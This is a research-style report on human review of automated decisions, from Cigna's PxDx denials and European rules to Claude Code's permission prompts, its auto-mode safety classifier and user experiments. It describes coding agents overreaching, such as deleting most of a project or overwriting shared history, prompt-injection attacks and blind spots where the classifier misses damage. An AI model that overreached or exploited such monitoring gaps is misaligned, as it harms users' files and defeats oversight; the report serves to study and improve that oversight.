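Two months later, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and would not prove the patients' case anyway, because its doctors could work efficiently by relying on evidence-based coverage policies. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one shouldn't matter much, since a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a simple lookup table as easily as that of a neural network.

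One more patient left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so only two named plaintiffs remain. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on October 30 the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. Both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to finish arguing over that request in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet ruled on how long the doctors spent on the denials.

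### European and British tests for a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. An organization could try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "OK" on every result.

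Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organization can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

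The GDPR doesn't govern Cigna's American patients, but PxDx is a useful test of the guidelines. Cigna's medical directors were licensed doctors with the authority to refuse. If the former employees are right, the directors didn't meet the condition on data, because they didn't open the patients' files. But a reviewer could meet all these conditions and still miss most errors. Many of the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment had the competence, the authority and the images in front of them.

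The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it refused to give details, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, since the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. The court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

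This test depends on how often the person follows the machine, which is the approval rate. That rate is weak evidence of careless review, but the court was asking which step determines the result. A score that settles almost every application determines the result whether or not the bank's staff think about it.

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also now lets organizations make solely automated decisions in most cases if they tell the people affected, let them contest the result and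 provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness is a modest remedy, since teaching Skitka's students about the bias reduced only their commission errors.

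For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if the requirement would be disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because earlier approvals can sway a reviewer, as they did when the nurse in San Francisco set aside her doubts because two colleagues had already approved the dose.

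These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 for most high-risk uses. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27 moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists, such as biometric identification and credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but doesn't expressly mention private insurers' handling of claims. Ordinary coding agents aren't on the list, so an approval gate for one would usually fall outside Article 14 even after 2027.

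None of these rules requires anyone to measure how many wrong decisions the reviewers catch. An organization can satisfy them with job descriptions, training records and an override button.

### Whether such rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that, according to the evidence, people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimizing the algorithms. An agency can justify adopting a flawed system by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

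Cigna's case fits this account fairly well. A former official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that his team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone" but that the company's lawyers approved it. A doctor's signature made a mismatch between two codes look like a medical judgment. Without the signature, Cigna would have had to defend letting software alone deny claims on medical grounds, which would have been much harder in states that require a doctor's review.

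Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. This is close to asking for a catch rate in advance. His evidence supports putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that a reviewer makes a system safe, though it doesn't show that oversight always fails. People do heed some warnings, such as those about malware sites.

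The main reply is that a human signature has value even if the signer catches nothing. Someone who receives a signed decision can ask the signer for reasons, and an investigator can count what each person signed. Van Terheyden became suspicious partly because a doctor who knew nothing about him had signed his letter. The scorecards listed denials by doctor, which let reporters show how fast the doctors worked. In court, the patients' claim for the money itself failed. The claims that survived relied on a promise or a law requiring a human decision, and they would have been weak if the plans and California law had allowed software to decide.

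Accountability of this kind depends on people using it, and few do. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. One of the plaintiffs had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but said he learned what it was only from the 2023 article. The judge ruled that, because of the letter, his state-law claim came too late. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that private Medicare plans, which cover older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so appeals reversed roughly one denial in ten. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the 80% isn't an error rate for all denials, but it does suggest that many wrong denials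 stood.

An appeal also helps only if the mistake can still be corrected. An insurer can pay a bill seven months late, but nobody can unsend an email or restore a deleted database that has no backup. When an action can't be undone, naming the approver mainly helps people work out afterwards what happened. It may also make the approver more careful beforehand, though the experiments on accountability gave mixed results on this.

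Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Someone who signs 121,000 denials in two months under a monthly speed scorecard risks becoming one. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they had time to review the denials and could refuse to sign without being penalized. With an AI agent, the approver is often the customer whose files are at risk. A record of their approvals gives them nobody new to appeal to, and it gives the agent's developer grounds to say that the customer agreed.

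## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who were signing decisions about strangers, people who answer a coding agent's permission prompts are usually protecting their own files, which gives them a better reason to look before they click. Much of the published evidence on whether they do concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic has released approval rates from ordinary use, results from an experiment with planted dangerous commands, and error rates for the software that now answers many of the prompts instead of the user. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it published most of these figures while arguing for fewer prompts.

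### What Claude Code asks and how users answer

A Claude Code user describes a task in a terminal or code editor, and the agent reads and edits files and runs commands until it finishes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in Manual mode can read files in the project folder freely, but it stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. Manual mode was the default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that introduced auto mode, called that default "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged that it kept people from starting a large task and walking away.

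Users can stop the prompts by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing an allow-rule that approves a type of command in advance. They can also start a session in bypassPermissions mode, which runs nearly everything without asking.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users were clicking "reflexively". Anthropic did not explain the increase. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have made fewer bad requests. Allow-rules should have lowered the approval rate, because they remove the most routine approvals from the count. Neither figure measures how many dangerous commands users approved.

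The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts a task. Anthropic treats the gap between 39% and 3% as evidence that people look harder at plans. The gap does show that users are willing to say no, but equally careful reviewers could produce both figures if wrong plans are much more common than wrong commands. A plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, and rejecting it is a natural way to get a better one, while a request to run the project's tests leaves little to improve.

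The figures on allow-rules are more worrying. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% have rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. It considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent. With a Python rule in place, the agent can write a program that deletes files and run it without a prompt. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a blanket one. In the second, about a quarter of active users did.

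Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions. In a safety case, the claim "a person approves every command" would therefore have been false for a quarter of interactive sessions, however carefully people read the prompts in the rest.

### What developers say about clicking through

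*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 70.1% also said they paid close attention to permissions, so some of them must count skimming as close attention.

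In the interviews, developers described becoming less careful with permission prompts. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another found reading every request exhausting. A third said that approving everything by hand defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These accounts sound like habituation, fatigue and impatience, respectively.

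In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they looked harder at unexpected requests. If they do, they should catch a harmful request more often when it is an obvious deletion than when it looks routine.

A developer who reviews an agent's code carefully doesn't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 79% of whom used Claude Code. Asked about seven types of action, 64% said they approved at least one type "often" or "very often" without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without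 close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven types of action, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than the others did. But developers who inspected diffs, which show line-by-line changes to the code, were less likely to skip close review for four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

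Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behavior, and people who approve prompts without looking are poor judges of how often they do it. Damage reports are limited in a different way, because they include only cases that went wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of file damage and related flaws. Of these, 97 concerned Claude Code, more than concerned any of the other 12 products, though Claude Code may also have had more users. Most of the 105 reports that involved user review came from users who had turned the prompts off. In one case, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, disabled its deletion protection to clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved a permanent loss.

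### One planted command per tester

To measure a catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

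Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers refused. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
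| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 116 commands in the middle column, which the classifier let through, show how much a person would add to it. If the testers' errors were independent of the classifier's, testers would have refused about 16 of these commands, matching their overall refusal rate of 13.6%. They refused 6, or about 5%. Adding a tester therefore raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, compared with the 90.5% expected from independent errors. With 1,053 separate trials, independent errors would produce so few extra catches less than 1% of the time.

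This is probably because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software. A second reviewer who judges from the same text as the first tends to make the same mistakes. Similarly, the nurse in San Francisco was reassured by approvals that rested on the same mistaken order.

Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands were used, which affects how to interpret these results. If the vendor rotated 20 commands, each would have appeared in about 50 sessions, and two commands that the classifier reliably misjudged could account for nearly all of its 116 misses. The 89% would then describe performance on 20 commands, and the gap between 6 and 16 might mean only that people found those two hard to recognize.

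Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. This pattern fits approval fatigue and habituation. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. If it didn't, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

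About 83% of testers approved a dangerous command near the start of a session, before they had seen many prompts. If fatigue explains the whole later decline in detection, it accounts for about 12 percentage points of misses, compared with 83 for whatever caused the early ones. Sending fewer prompts might prevent the decline but still leave people missing most dangerous commands.

### Whether the testers resemble real users

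The testers were working on someone else's code in an environment built for the study, so they had little to lose and might reasonably have approved almost anything to get on with the job. In the 2007 banking experiment, people who used their own passwords were less likely to continue past a warning than participants overall. Developers might likewise refuse more often when a command would delete their own work.

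Other features of the study would make people more likely to catch a bad command than they are in real use. People who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, and Anthropic describes the planted command as "clearly dangerous", while a real overreaching command often looks more like part of the job.

For people to match the classifier, 794 of the 910 testers who approved the command, or 87%, would have had to refuse it in their own work. Even if half of them would have refused, the catch rate would be about 57%. The artificial setting probably lowered the testers' score, but it is hard to believe that it accounts for the whole gap.

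The testers' expertise is also unclear. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption, as transcribed by Simon Willison, a developer who blogs about AI tools. Someone who tests software for a living may not know what a particular shell command does, and the results can't distinguish testers who didn't understand a command from experienced developers who didn't read the prompt.

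Anthropic published no review times, which would at least have identified testers who answered too fast to have read the prompt. The testers' low catch rate is therefore good evidence that the prompt failed, but it does little to explain why.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless commands in the same sessions. A reviewer who refuses everything catches 100% of dangerous commands. Judging by its other results, the classifier doesn't refuse everything, but the experiment alone doesn't show how well it or the testers distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones.

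### How the classifier decides

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, uses a classifier to check some of Claude Code's actions. Tools that can only read or search skip the classifier, as does anything covered by the user's narrow allow-rules. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, on the reasoning that the user can review and reverse them through version control, which records successive versions of the code. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. Auto mode ignores blanket allow-rules, such as the one for Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the check.

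The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. It checks an action against more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security settings or deploying to a live system. It then decides whether the user authorized the action. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them.

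The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. This addresses one source of automation bias, since fluent explanations often persuade human reviewers. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could plant instructions in them. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

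The check has two stages. A fast stage outputs "block" or "allow" without reasoning, and it leans toward blocking. If it blocks, a slower stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. The fast stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the slower stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff, which it could make deliberately because it had measured both rates.

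When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### How often the classifier misses

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreach in Anthropic employees' sessions (March) | 52 | 17% |
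| Invented attempts to send data outside (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in the tester study (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements (August) | not reported | 7% |

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic called "the honest number", is also the least precise, because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

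A user who reads the prompt has an advantage here because they know what they meant. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people may have stopped some of the actions that the classifier missed. In the tester study, the classifier missed only 6 of the 143 commands that people refused (4%), but the planted commands had no basis in the tester's request, which is what the classifier checks for. A careful user may therefore add more protection in real work than those 6 catches suggest, particularly when the danger comes from how the agent interpreted a vague request.

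In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. In its August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user who clicks through prompts, a much lower standard than careful review.

Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this includes the attacks Anthropic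 had used for the improvements. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%. Anthropic warns that neither the 12% nor the 7% is a miss rate for ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points.

Another commissioned test shows almost nothing about what the classifier adds, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which a web page or other source contained instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Claude models running without any permission checks, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models.

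### Tests by outside researchers

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent study, tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the permitted scope was ambiguous. It found a miss rate significantly higher than Anthropic's 17%, largely because edits to project files skip the classifier. An agent that can't get a destructive command approved may be able to produce the same result by editing a file. Because the study deliberately used ambiguous tasks, its rate would overstate the misses in a typical session, but it still applies to the vague requests that people often make.

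The classifier's other blind spot is code that the agent runs but didn't write. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *make clean && make*, a standard command for rebuilding a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it could remove old build files in one project and all the source code in another. The classifier can judge a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the script appears among the agent's actions, but not one that was already in the project, because Anthropic doesn't show the classifier the contents of files that the agent reads.

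To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Under auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% on an existing benchmark of 682 development tasks with less deliberate concealment. The researchers then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows a language model what changed. The harm rate fell to 6.9% on the concealed tasks and 10.0% on the benchmark.

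These results need qualifying because the researchers were promoting a rival method and built the concealed tasks around the weakness it addresses. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product as sold. But Caper used the same OpenAI model inside the same Claude Code software, so the comparison between the two approvers is fair.

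A person who sees only the command can't see its effects either, which could explain some of the 110 planted commands that neither the testers nor the classifier stopped. When the researchers gave their approver the full conversation but no information about effects, it became stricter but no better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. It still allowed harm in 17.6% of the concealed tasks, and it wrongly blocked 61.8% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

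Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the tester study. The nearest independent check is Yan's experiment with 113 people, who explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that got through.

### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm at that level that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity it checked.

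These users chose their own mode, and the two groups were probably doing different work. Anthropic advises people to review changes to live systems by hand. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic post about customers, describes an engineer at Gusto, a payroll and benefits company, who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure. If careful users follow this advice, the riskiest work would be concentrated in the manual group. Since a 7 on the scale means damage to a live system, that group would have more serious harm even if its members reviewed everything well.

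How Anthropic selected the sessions could also distort the comparison. It reports harm as a share of flagged sessions, but doesn't say how many sessions in each mode were flagged or left unflagged. If its systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because a block by the classifier looked suspicious, the auto-mode percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer. Some harm in the manual group may also have come from commands that no person approved, because an allow-rule let them through. Such harm would still be evidence against Manual mode as people use it, but not against human review.

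Customers' accounts are even weaker evidence. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one needless block.

Anthropic's summary that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure needs the same care. Of the tests Anthropic describes in detail, only the tester study and the comparison of flagged sessions involved people approving actions. Apollo and Trajectory Labs tested the classifier and the models without comparing them with a human reviewer.

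Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It says that auto mode makes it practical to leave its models working for hours, and that teams using the mode complete about 25% more code changes. Vorwerck adds that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and Anthropic did publish the unflattering 17% figure. But an outside group with access to the planted commands and the individual answers could quickly settle several of these doubts.

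### The new default, and what rivals do

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an option for Team customers. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions from version 2.1.283, without limiting it to particular plans. Organizations can set a different mode or turn auto mode off. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. The figures behind the decision come from Claude Code, so they don't show how well the classifier judges work in the other apps.

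Coding agents differ in which actions need the user's approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft's VS Code Copilot ask before editing project files, as Claude Code did in Manual mode, while Cursor, OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex edit them without asking. A 97% approval rate in one product is therefore weak evidence about the others, because their users are asked to approve different actions.

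Codex's automatic reviewer is the closest equivalent to auto mode. By default, it reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so it wouldn't check actions that cause damage inside the project. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with the reviewer on, compared with 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. This suggests that the reviewer helped a good deal, but the test doesn't allow a fair comparison of the two products, because the attackers had developed their methods against an older Claude model and the setup left out both companies' own browser protections. OpenAI also released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

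Auto mode still leaves some decisions to people. Claude Code asks before it runs certain commands that would delete critical folders, and before any action for which the user has written a rule requiring approval. Some customers use such controls to reserve particular decisions for people. For example, an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails and Slack messages to other people.

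Permission prompts return after the classifier has blocked the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, and these prompts are the hardest for a user to judge. Given the earlier blocks, the requests are probably far more likely to be dangerous than the ones users used to approve 97% of the time. The user may also have been away for hours and need to reconstruct what the agent was doing. Anthropic has not published how often users catch dangerous requests at these prompts.

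## Asking each time, automated review or standing rules: a 113-person experiment

Anthropic's tester study compared human approval with a classifier on coding tasks. Yan made a similar comparison with everyday errands and people who don't work in software, and added a third design in which users set standing rules, each covering a whole type of action, before the agent starts. The people who set rules let the most unwanted actions through, although the design is attractive because it lets people decide once, in plain terms, about consequences such as spending money or deleting something.

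### One simulated day under three designs

Yan recruited US residents through an online testing service in August 2026. Each participant supervised a scripted assistant for a simulated day of 18 actions, which involved sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The day's stated goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that the participant hadn't requested. Every prompt described the action in the same plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

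Participants in the approve-all group allowed or denied every action themselves. In the automated-review group, a language model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. Yan generated the model's decisions once, before the study, so they were the same for everyone in the group. The model let 8 required actions run and sent 10 actions to the participants, including all 7 that were overreach.

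The rules group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. "Ask" meant a prompt appeared each time. Five required actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approve-all group (34 people) | Automated-review group (44) | Rules group (35) |
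|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | at most 97.1% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The 97.1% is an upper limit because "never" rules blocked 11 of the rules group's 385 required actions, and participants may have refused others when asked.

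After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approve-all group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40% but saved little time. The rules group spent about 98 seconds per person answering prompts and the remaining 31 or so setting the rules. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, because people set the rules only once.

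The automated-review group had the best chance of catching overreach. It was the subject of 7 of their 10 prompts, compared with 7 of 18 for the approve-all group, and Yan had told them that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fit the request. They still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the approve-all group. Doctors at Johns Hopkins Bayview likewise paid no more attention to the remaining alerts after the hospital removed the less serious ones.

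### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. They chose "never" for 16 rules and "allow" for 10. The group faced 245 overreach actions, seven per person. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 90% had a person's explicit approval.

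"Ask" is a natural choice when one rule has to cover very different cases. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the airport ride. Before setting the rules, participants had judged two examples in each category. In 53 of the 66 cases where their two answers differed, they chose "ask". But they also chose it in 10 of the 22 cases where both answers were "never" or both were "allow".

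The private-information category shows the downside of this caution. Both actions in it were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. If all 35 had, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, about the same as the automated-review group, instead of 40%. Participants had no way of knowing this when they set the rules.

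Choosing "ask" doesn't fully explain the result, because it only put people in the same position as the approve-all group. If the rules group had refused prompts for overreach as often as that group did, it would have blocked about 61% overall. It blocked less because it approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40% in the approve-all group.

Part of this difference comes from who saw the prompts. The 10 people who chose "never" for private information were probably the most protective of it, and they were not shown those prompts. Of the 23 who saw a request to read their private messages, 17 (74%) approved it. Counting all 35 participants, including two whose "allow" rules let the action run, the assistant read the messages in 19 cases (54%), still well above the 35% in the approve-all group. People may also relax once they have set rules, but the experiment can't show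 whether they did.

The difference wasn't created by later recruitment, which added people only to the rules group to even out the numbers after Yan had assigned people to the three groups at random. Among the first 100 submissions, before the extra recruitment, the gaps were larger, at 25 points with the approve-all group and 19 with the automated-review group, although that comparison includes only 16 rule-setters.

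A real product would also need software to sort each tool into the right category. Yan built a version in which a language model sorts tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The experiment used categories that Yan had checked in advance, so its results don't include these errors.

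### Which actions people refused

This table shows how many people approved each overreach action when prompted. The numbers for the rules group vary because only people with an "ask" rule saw the prompt.

| Overreach action | Approve-all group | Automated-review group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
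| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

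Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, which was free and arguably helpful. Excluding it raises the share of overreach blocked to 68% in the approve-all group, 60% in the automated-review group and about 45% in the rules group, so the call doesn't account for the gap between the groups.

People refused the public post most often, perhaps because they could easily imagine embarrassment or a burglary. Otherwise, the approve-all group treated very different actions alike. The insurance, the deletion, the bank records and the private messages each got 12 approvals from the group's 34 members. People refused the permanent deletion no more often than a $12 purchase.

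The rules group was also lenient about deletion. Yan's totals imply that 5 of its 10 "allow" rules were for deletion, and that only one person chose "never" for it. Participants may have been thinking of junk mail, since one of the examples they had just judged was an obvious duplicate. A product that relies on users to guard against permanent loss should probably have separate categories for emptying the trash and destroying a record.

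### Whether the approvals were mistakes

Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's goals didn't require it. That is a fair test of whether the agent exceeded its instructions, but not of whether the approval was a mistake. Someone who approves a $25 lounge pass may simply want one, in which case the approval prompt has worked. This explanation is much less plausible for the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study.

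Participants' earlier answers help separate the two. The rules group saw 56 prompts for overreach actions that matched an example the same person had answered "never" to minutes earlier. They approved 24 of these (43%), and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. Those 24 were about 18% of the group's 133 approvals of overreach. Some participants may have changed their minds when they saw a specific request, while others may have approved it without thinking. The remaining approvals show even less about whether the person wanted the action.

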